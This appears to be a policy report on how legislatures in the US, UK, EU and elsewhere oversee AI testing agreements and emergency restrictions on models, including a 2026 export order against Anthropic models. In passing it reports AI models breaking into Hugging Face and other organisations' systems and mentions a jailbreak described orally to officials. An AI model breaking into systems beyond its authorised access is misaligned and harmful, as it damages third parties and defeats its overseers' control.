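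**Freedom of information requests** are open to the public as well as MPs, and departments normally have 20 working days to reply. AISI is part of a government department, so the law covers it. Officials can withhold material that would harm foreign relations or a company's commercial interests if the public interest favours secrecy, and those two exemptions could cover much of a testing agreement. A request for the date, title and parties of each agreement is harder to refuse than one for the text. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a partner in the Alignment Project, is exempt from the law, so researchers would have to request its papers from another public body that holds copies.

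Budget scrutiny is weaker than in Washington. The Commons approves AISI's money within a much larger departmental budget, and MPs cannot propose an increase. A committee can still ask how the money was spent, including how much staff time went on foreign partnerships.

Debates are not binding, though they can draw out admissions. Chapman came to the March debate with a prepared defence of the 2010 Act, but agreed to consider asking each department how many non-binding instruments it had signed.

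### Proposals to give AISI's work a legal basis

The Labour government elected in 2024 initially said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government also promised a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models. More than a year later, AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation.

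On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. Governments usually answer such reports within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January.

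The regulator would be separate from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* makes the same distinction, arguing that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may well tell a scientific partner things they would keep from an enforcement agency. But a regulator without AISI's expertise would depend on AISI's advice, so companies might become guarded with both.

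Ministers declined to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but were exploring targeted measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In October Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

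Within days the government had tabled a clause that went much further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, access to models would no longer depend entirely on goodwill. Enforcement would be difficult, though, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. If Britain demanded a model and the United States asked the company to withhold it, the company could release the model later in Britain.

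A statute could help Parliament even if it gave AISI no new powers over companies. It could require the institute to report every year on its agreements, the models it had tested and those it had requested but not received. Under such a law, MPs would eventually have learned about Mythos 5.1 from AISI even if no journalist had found out. They would have learned much sooner if AISI also had to report a lost partnership within 30 days.

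The next large commitment may come before any of this is law. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit. If it is a political statement, as G20 texts usually are, neither House will have a vote on it under the 2010 Act. Byrne's committee is already taking evidence on Britain's part in securing a global AI safety convention that year. MPs can use that inquiry to ask ministers what they intend to negotiate and whether they want the result to be binding, before either is decided.

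## How the European Union and other countries handle the same problem

The European Parliament can vote down a treaty, and has done so more than once. It has much less power over memoranda of understanding. The EU's highest court has held that the member states' governments must approve them, while Parliament has only been promised that it will be told about them.

### Treaties under Article 218

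Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes binding agreements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, authorises the talks and decides whether to sign the agreement and, later, whether to conclude it. Concluding the agreement commits the EU to it.

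The Council needs Parliament's consent before it can conclude an agreement that:

- covers a field in which Parliament and the Council normally pass laws jointly;
- has important implications for the EU budget;
- creates a specific institutional framework for cooperation;
- makes another country an associate of the EU;
- takes the EU into the European Convention on Human Rights.

Most binding AI agreements would need the European Parliament's consent because Parliament and the Council passed the EU's AI Act jointly in 2024. For other agreements, the Council usually has to ask for Parliament's opinion but can ignore it. Parliament has no vote on agreements that are exclusively about foreign and security policy, which could well include a treaty on military AI.

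Parliament can only accept or reject a text, but a rejection can change the terms. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 against an agreement that gave US counter-terrorism officials data on European bank transfers. The Commission then negotiated a version with more safeguards, which Parliament approved in July. This is a useful precedent for AI because the agreement involved sensitive data that a private company held and a foreign government wanted. But the first version had taken effect provisionally ten days before the vote, which could be long enough for AI test results to leave Europe permanently.

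Parliament can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. It did this in 2014 for an agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada. In 2017 the court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood.

Even when Parliament has no vote, Article 218 entitles it to be informed immediately and fully at every stage. In 2011 the Council signed an agreement with Mauritius on suspected pirates but did not send Parliament the text for three months. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Council's decision to sign in *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2014), and did the same for a similar agreement with Tanzania in *Parliament v Council* (2016). Both times the court kept the decision's effects in place, so the Council kept the agreement.

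Parliament and the Commission have a separate agreement, revised in 2026, on how this works day to day. Its text appears in the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026). If a treaty needs Parliament's consent, the Commission must give Parliament the same information it gives the Council, including draft negotiating texts, and explain whether it took up Parliament's comments. If the treaty doesn't need consent, the Commission gives Parliament the negotiating directives and reports on the talks' progress and outcome. Parliament can also ask the Commission to take members to an international conference as observers, normally with four weeks' notice. Observers cannot negotiate, but at an AI summit they would hear what the Commission was promising.

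The Council of the European Union (2026) objects to parts of the revision. In a draft letter, it insisted that Parliament has a right to be informed during negotiations but not to be consulted, and it reserved the right to go to court. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, a lawsuit was unlikely because Parliament had approved the revision by 446 votes to 100. Tovo, in *The new Framework Agreement*, finds the changes broadly compatible with the EU treaties.

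### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on AI shows the Article 218 procedure from beginning to end. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU and its Council.

In November 2022, EU ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI. On 28 August 2024 they decided to sign it, and the EU did so on 5 September, the day it opened for signature. Parliament did not vote until 11 March 2026, when it consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers concluded the convention on 21 April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

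Parliament therefore voted on a text it could not amend, 18 months after the signature. A refusal would have embarrassed the Commission but changed little inside the EU. Under *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU will carry out the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. The convention also excludes activities that protect national security interests, so it would not cover much of the testing that security agencies do.

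The decision had a larger effect on national parliaments. Ministers reasoned that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that only the EU has the power to join it. As a result, the parliaments in Berlin, Madrid and Warsaw have no ratification to vote on. That could change if the EU can't get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will run the convention. In that case, the Commission should propose letting member states join alongside the EU.

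The Conference of the Parties will also make recommendations on how to interpret the convention. The Council will adopt the EU's position on any decision there that has legal effects, and the Commission only has to inform Parliament. Members who care how the convention develops will need to follow those meetings, but they will not have a second vote to bargain with.

The EU's ratification did not bring the convention into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Canada, Japan, Iceland and Israel had signed but not ratified the convention by mid-June 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

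### Who approves a non-binding arrangement?

The leading case, C-660/13, began with a Swiss payment to Croatia. Switzerland contributes money to poorer EU countries in return for access to the EU's market. It promised these contributions in a 2006 memorandum, having told the EU that it could not make a binding agreement on the subject. After Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Commission negotiated an addendum under which Switzerland would offer Croatia 45 million francs over five years. Two commissioners signed the addendum that November without asking the Council to approve the text.

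The Council and the Commission agreed that the addendum was not binding and that Article 218 did not apply. The Commission argued that it could sign because it represents the EU abroad, the Council had asked for the talks, and the result matched the Council's position. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Council v Commission* (2016). It held that deciding whether a finished text still serves the EU's interests is policy-making, which the EU treaties assign to the Council. An earlier instruction to negotiate cannot replace that decision, because nobody knows at that stage what the text will contain.

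This reasoning applies well to AI, because ministers who authorise talks on "joint testing" cannot tell whether the final arrangement will cover published or unreleased models.

Parliament took no part in the case and gained nothing directly from it. By December 2017 the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had agreed on procedures for getting texts to the Council in time, according to the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017). The comparable commitment to Parliament is a single sentence in the 2026 revision, under which the Commission "shall inform Parliament" when it negotiates and concludes a non-binding agreement, subject to the rules on confidential information.

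The sentence sets no deadline and does not mention drafts or texts. According to the committee report recommending the revision, members would receive information on memoranda at all stages of negotiation, but the agreement guarantees that only for binding ones. The Commission could probably comply by announcing a memorandum after signing it. Members should ask for a more precise practice before a dispute arises.

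### The AI Office and its foreign partners

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose AI models, entered into an "administrative arrangement" with Singapore in November 2024. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists joint testing of general-purpose models, shared tools and benchmarks, research, and exchanges of information as areas of cooperation. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, signed the arrangement for the European side.

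It is unclear whether the Council had to approve the AI safety arrangement with Singapore. The European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) describes the signatories as "the Commission services", which suggests a working arrangement between administrations rather than a commitment by the EU. The Commission also presented the arrangement as a product of the EU's 2023 digital partnership with Singapore. It could argue that the Swiss case concerned a large payment, whereas this arrangement concerns technical work.

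The last point doesn't help much, because the judges held that matching an existing policy is not enough. The Council of the European Union's lawyers have also rejected the argument about who signed. They wrote in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016) that the judgment covers any non-binding instrument whose content involves the EU, even if an institution or a "service" presents it as its own. They also read the judgment as requiring the Council's permission to open talks. The Council won the case, and its lawyers' interpretation goes further than the court did. Still, choosing a foreign partner for testing AI models looks more like policy than administration, so the Commission would be safer asking for the Council's approval. Neither announcement mentions that approval, though the Council may have given it.

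A member of the European Parliament could ask the Commission when the Council approved the talks and the text, and request a copy. Commissioners must attend committee meetings when invited unless they have a good reason not to. The committee's chair can also request confidential material, but if it came from Singapore, the Commission can share it only with Singapore's consent. A foreign institute can therefore keep its test results from Parliament even when the Commission has them.

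The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities that have agreed to protect it. Singapore's AI safety institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University and does not appear to be a regulatory authority. A committee should also ask what the AI Office may send to the institute and on what legal basis.

### Spain: a register without a significance test

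Spain's 2014 law on treaties is unusual because it explicitly covers non-binding agreements. It defines them as statements of intent or commitments with political, technical or logistical content that create no international obligations. Before signing one, a public body must get a legal opinion on what kind of agreement it is. After signing, it must send a copy to the foreign ministry, which keeps a register.

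If Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, signed a memorandum with UK AISI on testing methods, it would have to register the memorandum even if the work was routine. An American agency could decide that a similar text was too insignificant to report. The Spanish law also applies to regional governments and public universities, so moving the work to a public university laboratory would not avoid registration.

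But the law does not require anyone to send these texts to the Cortes, Spain's parliament. The constitution requires the Cortes to authorise treaties that are political or military, affect basic rights, cost public money or need legislation, and the government must promptly inform it of other treaties. A member who wants to see a memorandum, however, has to ask for it. Any deputy in the lower house can request documents from the administration, which has 30 days to supply them or give legal reasons for refusing. The register makes such a request easier, because the foreign ministry should know that the document exists.

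### Australia: a committee that can look at memoranda if asked

Australia's government has sent treaties to Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties since 1996. It presents each treaty to Parliament with an analysis of the national interest. The committee normally has 15 sitting days to report, or 20 for a major treaty. The government usually waits for the report before committing the country, but it can reject the committee's advice, and Parliament has no vote on the treaty itself.

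Memoranda do not go to the committee automatically. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed in a memorandum of understanding to share information on AI risks and testing. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) notes that Australia's AI Safety Institute was still being set up at the time. An agreement that shapes a new institute's work from the start deserves some scrutiny, even if it is modest and non-binding.

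The committee could provide it, because either chamber or a minister can refer an "international instrument" to it, and the term is broad enough to cover a memorandum. The government has no majority in the Senate, so opposition and minor-party senators could make the referral if they voted together. They could also order ministers to produce the full text. Ministers sometimes refuse such orders by claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest, but they have to make that claim openly.

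### Canada: 21 sitting days for treaties only

Canada's government adopted a policy in 2008 of presenting treaties to the House of Commons, with an explanatory memorandum, at least 21 sitting days before ratifying them. Members can debate and vote on a treaty, but the vote does not bind the government. Because this is a policy and not a statute, ministers can make exceptions in urgent cases.

The AI convention, which Canada signed in February 2025, would go through this process before ratification. *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, July 2026) reports a memorandum between the two countries' AI safety institutes. That memorandum does not have to go through the process. Under the policy, MPs therefore get notice of the general principles for AI testing but not of the practical cooperation.

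Canadian MPs have a stronger tool in the House's power to order documents. In 2021 opposition parties used their combined majority to demand records about two scientists dismissed from a government laboratory in Winnipeg, and about a shipment of viruses to a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The government refused, citing national security, and went to court. A special committee of MPs later examined the papers with help from former judges, and the government released about 600 pages in February 2024. The dispute took nearly three years, a long time in AI research, but it produced a workable way to examine a sensitive research partnership. MPs could agree on a similar panel for AI before they need one.

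### South Korea: no vote on the memorandum, but a vote on the money

South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for several kinds of treaty, including those that impose a major financial burden or need legislation. The government does not treat memoranda as treaties. In November 2025 it signed a memorandum with the United States on $350 billion of Korean investment and argued that it needed no consent because it was not binding. The opposition demanded a ratification vote.

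The Assembly had no formal vote on the memorandum, but it could still delay the most important promise, the investment, because the government needed a new law to organise it. The ruling party introduced a bill that month. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs because the Assembly had not yet passed the bill.

South Korea's legislators have much less influence over the memorandum with Canada's AI safety institute or the Technology Prosperity Deal with Washington, at least while officials can carry them out with existing staff and budgets. The courts may not help either. In 2019 the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to a 2015 agreement with Japan on women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. It held that the agreement was not a treaty, partly because the government had not put it through treaty procedures such as seeking the Assembly's consent.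 This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a government that doesn't seek the Assembly's consent strengthens its case that it didn't need to.

### Attempts to write common guidelines

The Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States, adopted *Guidelines on Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* in 2020. Duncan Hollis, who later criticised the State Department's reporting record, led the work. The guidelines are advisory, but they address several problems that AI memoranda raise.

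Governments use different tests to decide whether a text is binding. Some look mainly at what the parties intended, others at the wording and circumstances, so two governments can sign the same memorandum and disagree about its status. The guidelines recommend that the parties state in the text whether it is binding. Under the guidelines, an agreement between ministries or agencies can be a treaty, a political commitment or a contract, depending on its terms. Many agreements between AI institutes are of this type. A legislature could reasonably ask for a clause on legal status in each one, since the clause would be easy to add and would settle most arguments about which disclosure rules apply.

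The guidelines also encourage governments to keep public registers of their international agreements, not only treaties. Spain's law comes closer to this than most countries' practice, but its register was designed for administrators rather than the public.

The International Law Commission took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau, a French law professor, to lead the project. The commission is preparing draft conclusions on how to tell these agreements from treaties and what legal effects they can have. Some governments object to the word "agreements" in the project's title because they use it only for binding texts. The conclusions should help lawyers classify a memorandum, but they are unlikely to specify a government's obligations to its own parliament, which are a matter of national law.

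### The systems compared

In the table, "block" means a formal power to stop the agreement itself. Every legislature listed can also refuse money or legislation that an agreement needs.

| System | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments | Timing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate consent for treaties; reports to Congress on executive agreements | Reports to Congress on qualifying instruments | Report by the end of the month after signing | Senate can refuse treaties; stopping other agreements takes a law |
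| United Kingdom | Government lays treaties before both Houses | No general duty to disclose | 21 sitting days before ratification | Commons can repeatedly delay a treaty; no vote on memoranda |
| European Union | Parliament's consent for most AI treaties | Council approves; Commission informs Parliament | Information at every stage for treaties; no deadline for other instruments | Parliament can refuse consent to treaties only |
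| Spain | Cortes authorises major treaties and receives information on the rest | Foreign ministry registers them; deputies can request copies | Authorisation before Spain is bound; registration after signing | Cortes can refuse major treaties only |
| Australia | Committee reviews treaties | Committee reviews them only on referral | Usually 15 or 20 sitting days before Australia is bound | None |
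| Canada | Government presents treaties to the Commons | No general duty to disclose | 21 sitting days before ratification | None |
| South Korea | Assembly's consent for listed kinds of treaty | No consent needed | Consent before ratification | Assembly can refuse listed treaties only |

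## How to fit review to the speed of model releases

Under the Case Act, four months can pass between when a non-binding instrument is signed and when it is published, and AI developers may release several major models in that time. Suppose CAISI and a foreign institute sign a qualifying memorandum on 1 June, effective that day. On the same day, a developer gives the government a new model for the 30 days of testing that President Trump's June 2026 executive order allows.

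| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The memorandum takes effect and the model tests begin |
| 16 June | Deadline for CAISI's department to send the text to the State Department |
| 1 July | The 30 days of testing end, and the developer can release the model |
| 31 July | Deadline for the State Department to report the memorandum to Congress |
| 29 September | Deadline for the State Department to publish it |

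A 30-day review that started at signing would also end on 1 July, so it could keep pace with the tests. If it started only when Congress received the text, it could last until 30 August. Britain's period of 21 sitting days would end around 7 July if it started on 1 June and both Houses sat four days a week. If it started in mid-July, the summer recess would extend it into the autumn.

The example is close to the worst case for Congress, since a memorandum signed on 30 June would have the same 31 July deadline. The 30 days of testing are also a maximum. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order doesn't require a developer to wait for the testers to finish.

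In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. OpenAI gave selected customers its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June and released them to everyone on 9 July. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. If officials had signed the memorandum on 1 June, Congress might not have received it until three weeks after the public got GPT-5.6, and the public might not have been able to read it until four weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. Those dates assume that the State Department met its deadlines, which it often misses.

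### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the restriction 18 days later, so a 30-day review would have outlasted the order. Fable 5 was similar to Mythos 5 but had added safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for the public. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

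At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

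Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, but he gave no facts to support this concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had described a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) only orally. The company said it essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns.

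Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Lawfare explained that this kind of notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once and avoids the public comment period for a new rule. The department had often sent such letters to restrict chip exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

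The law probably does not cover a model people use over the internet. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the department's own export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a "release". The 2018 Act also ties interim controls to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The department lifted the order before any court settled these questions, and the Act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review.

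There is no public sign that the department told Congress about the order beforehand. Anthropic announced it the same evening, so members could learn of it at the same time as the public. Four days later Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, had still not been briefed on the reasons, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026). On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They had worked out the order's probable legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts. They asked for answers by 26 June and offered a classified meeting.

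Kessler answered some of these questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, after the restriction had ended. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and indicated that CAISI does such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the ranking member, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

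Meeks may be able to get information without hearings. If the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction asks, the 2018 Act requires the executive to hand over information obtained under the Act. That would probably cover Anthropic's submissions to the department, though perhaps not the officials' own analysis. In July, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's ranking member, had used a statutory power to demand information about export controls on AI chips. She and Meeks could make a similar demand about models.

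Lutnick ended the restriction in two steps, exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting it for both models on 30 June. In his 30 June letter, quoted in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, he wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The company also tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The result was very like a new testing agreement. Anthropic accepted the terms while two of its best models were off the market, and Congress had no part in setting them.

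### The request to OpenAI

The restriction on GPT-5.6 is harder to trace because the government made a request and issued no known order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the models to a small group of customers after showing officials what the models could do. The company sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the models publicly 13 days later, after what Stan (2026) described as a government review in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

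OpenAI could have refused under the June executive order, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. His remark supports the argument in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only.

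When the administration issues an order, a committee can ask for a copy, but when it makes a request, the only record may be emails or notes of a call. In a 3 August letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office, five Democratic senators asked about the legal authority for such requests, more than three weeks after GPT-5.6 became public. They argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set in law.

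### When Congress is away

In mid-September the House was about to leave for an election recess lasting until early November. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In a separate letter, ten members of both parties urged House leaders to take up AI legislation, noting that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had broken into Hugging Face. FedScoop reported that Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early.

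The White House announced its AI dialogue with China during the recess, and Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. A 30-day review starting on 18 September would have ended on 18 October, before the House could hold a normal vote. A 60-day review would have run until 17 November, giving members a week or two to act after they returned.

Members can still write letters during a recess, and their staff can receive briefings. Members can also propose bills, as Liccardo and Kiley did on 22 September, but nobody can force a floor vote. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 partly addresses this problem for military action. If Congress is away when the president reports the use of force, 30 per cent of the members of either chamber can petition its presiding officer for a recall. The officers of both chambers then jointly ask the president to reconvene Congress. An AI law could apply the same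 procedure to a restriction on a model or an emergency transfer of test results, though members may be reluctant to return weeks before an election.

### Acting first and answering soon after

Congress has already passed laws that let the president act quickly if an explanation follows. These laws have been better at getting presidents to notify Congress than at stopping them from acting.

For covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, the president must approve a written finding and normally report it to the intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit this notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires the president to inform the committees "in a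 timely fashion" and explain why notice wasn't given beforehand.

The word "timely" is a weakness in the law. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and did not tell Congress, which learned of them in November after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress tightened the law in 1991 but did not replace "timely" with a number of days.

Briefing so few people can also leave them unable to evaluate what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of a handful of members briefed on a secret NSA surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff.

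The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to leave safely. The reporting deadline works tolerably well, since presidents have sent well over a hundred reports, but the withdrawal deadline does not. Only one report, from President Ford in 1975, cited the provision that starts the 60 days, and the operation was already over when he sent it. President Obama continued air operations over Libya past the limit in 2011 by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities".

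How well an expiry date limits emergency powers depends largely on who can renew them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

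An expiry date has more force if only Congress can extend the power. The NSA had used a provision of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That provision lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. Officials wanted the power back, so members could insist on changes.

Canada's Emergencies Act combines several of these features. The cabinet can declare an emergency at once but must put it to both houses within seven sitting days. A public order emergency lapses after 30 days unless the cabinet extends it, and an inquiry must follow. Justin Trudeau's government declared one on 14 February 2022 in response to protesters blocking streets in Ottawa. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later, and the government revoked it on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating. The inquiry reported within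 a year. The Act is the best of these models for AI, because the government could act immediately but knew it would soon have to defend its decision in public.

### An AI version

Congress could review the standing rules for testing and restricting models once, before officials use them, so members would not have to approve each test. The rules would specify which official can restrict a model, what statute and evidence the official needs, and how the developer can respond. Once Congress had reviewed a partnership between CAISI and a foreign institute, CAISI would only have to give Congress a short notice each time it sent sensitive results abroad.

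Officials would then have 48 hours to report each restriction to the leaders of the committees that oversee the agencies involved. The notice could fit on two pages. It would name the model, the restriction, the legal authority and the officials who agreed to it. It would also summarise the evidence and what the developer must do to end the restriction. Each leader should be able to share the notice with at least one technical adviser who has a security clearance. The rest of the committee could receive an unclassified version within a week.

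The reporting duty has to cover requests as well as orders, or officials could avoid it by phoning the company instead of issuing an order. A workable definition would include any communication in which an official asks a developer to delay a model, withdraw it or limit its customers.

A restriction could lapse after 30 days unless the executive renewed it, which it could do once, for another 30 days, by giving written reasons. Keeping the restriction after that would require a vote in Congress, with floor consideration guaranteed in both chambers. The full 60 days would have covered most of the 2026 election recess. But if Congress were too divided to act, a lapse could leave a dangerous model unrestricted, so members would have to be ready to vote on a restriction they supported.

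In the Anthropic case, Rounds would have received his notice by 14 June, two days before he said he was still waiting. The order would have expired on 12 July, after Lutnick lifted it, but the 30-day limit might still have affected the negotiations. A company facing an order with no end date has strong reasons to accept whatever terms restore its product, whereas one facing a 30-day order can wait for it to expire. A developer with a real security problem could also wait, which is the argument for allowing renewal.

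Deadlines also need a penalty. Congress began requiring yearly explanations for late Case Act reports in 1978 and later restricted funds to make the reports more timely, according to GAO, but nearly a third were still late in the recent audit. An AI law could make a restriction lapse automatically if officials missed the 48-hour deadline. The developer would then have a strong reason to check whether officials had met the deadline, and could go to court if the law allowed.

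### Leaks, delays and reviews that come too late

The executive can object that even a short notice may leak. An early leak about a jailbreak would help attackers, and news of a restriction can move markets. The five senators wrote that one Chinese AI laboratory's shares roughly doubled after the June suspension, so an investor who knew about that order in advance could have profited greatly.

This is a good reason to notify Congress after a particular decision rather than before it, but not to wait weeks. Anthropic published the news within hours, and Reuters had seen the letter by 15 June, so keeping the reasons from Rounds on 16 June protected very little, unless they included technical detail that a classified annex could have carried. Small groups in Congress can also keep secrets. Leaders of the intelligence committees knew about Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan for months before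 the 2011 raid that killed him, and the information did not leak.

A report after the decision would not delay a release either. Reviewing the standing rules would take time, but it would happen once, and developers could keep testing and releasing models under the existing rules while Congress considered the new ones.

The objection that review after the fact comes too late is stronger. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could not get those 18 days back, and a later vote cannot retrieve test results that CAISI has already sent abroad. Congress should therefore keep advance review for irreversible acts.

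A restriction on access is reversible, and officials are likely to use the power again. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. If members had received a proper account of the first case by 14 June, they could have questioned the legal basis before the second. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about flexibility, since a rigid rule may not fit the next jailbreak, but a 48-hour report would leave officials free to choose their response.

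A committee that received reports only on restrictions would still miss the opposite mistake of clearing a model too soon. If the account given to Reuters is right, officials approved Fable 5 and then restricted it within three days of its release. A committee would want to know whether the testers missed something or someone overruled them. Officials could give the committee a classified list of clearances every three months, so that members could compare them with later incidents.

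### A wait before a model helps build the next one

A review tied to release also misses models that companies use only internally. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised this gap with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in August, after unreleased models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to the senator's office (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

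*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule that would apply earlier, under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, adopted a 14-day version and postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

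If a developer finished training a model on 1 June, a 14-day wait would end on 15 June, a 60-day wait on 31 July and a 90-day wait on 30 August. Two weeks would barely be enough to arrange a classified briefing. Either of the longer waits would leave enough time for a month of government tests and a report to the relevant committees before the developer started using the model to work on its successor.

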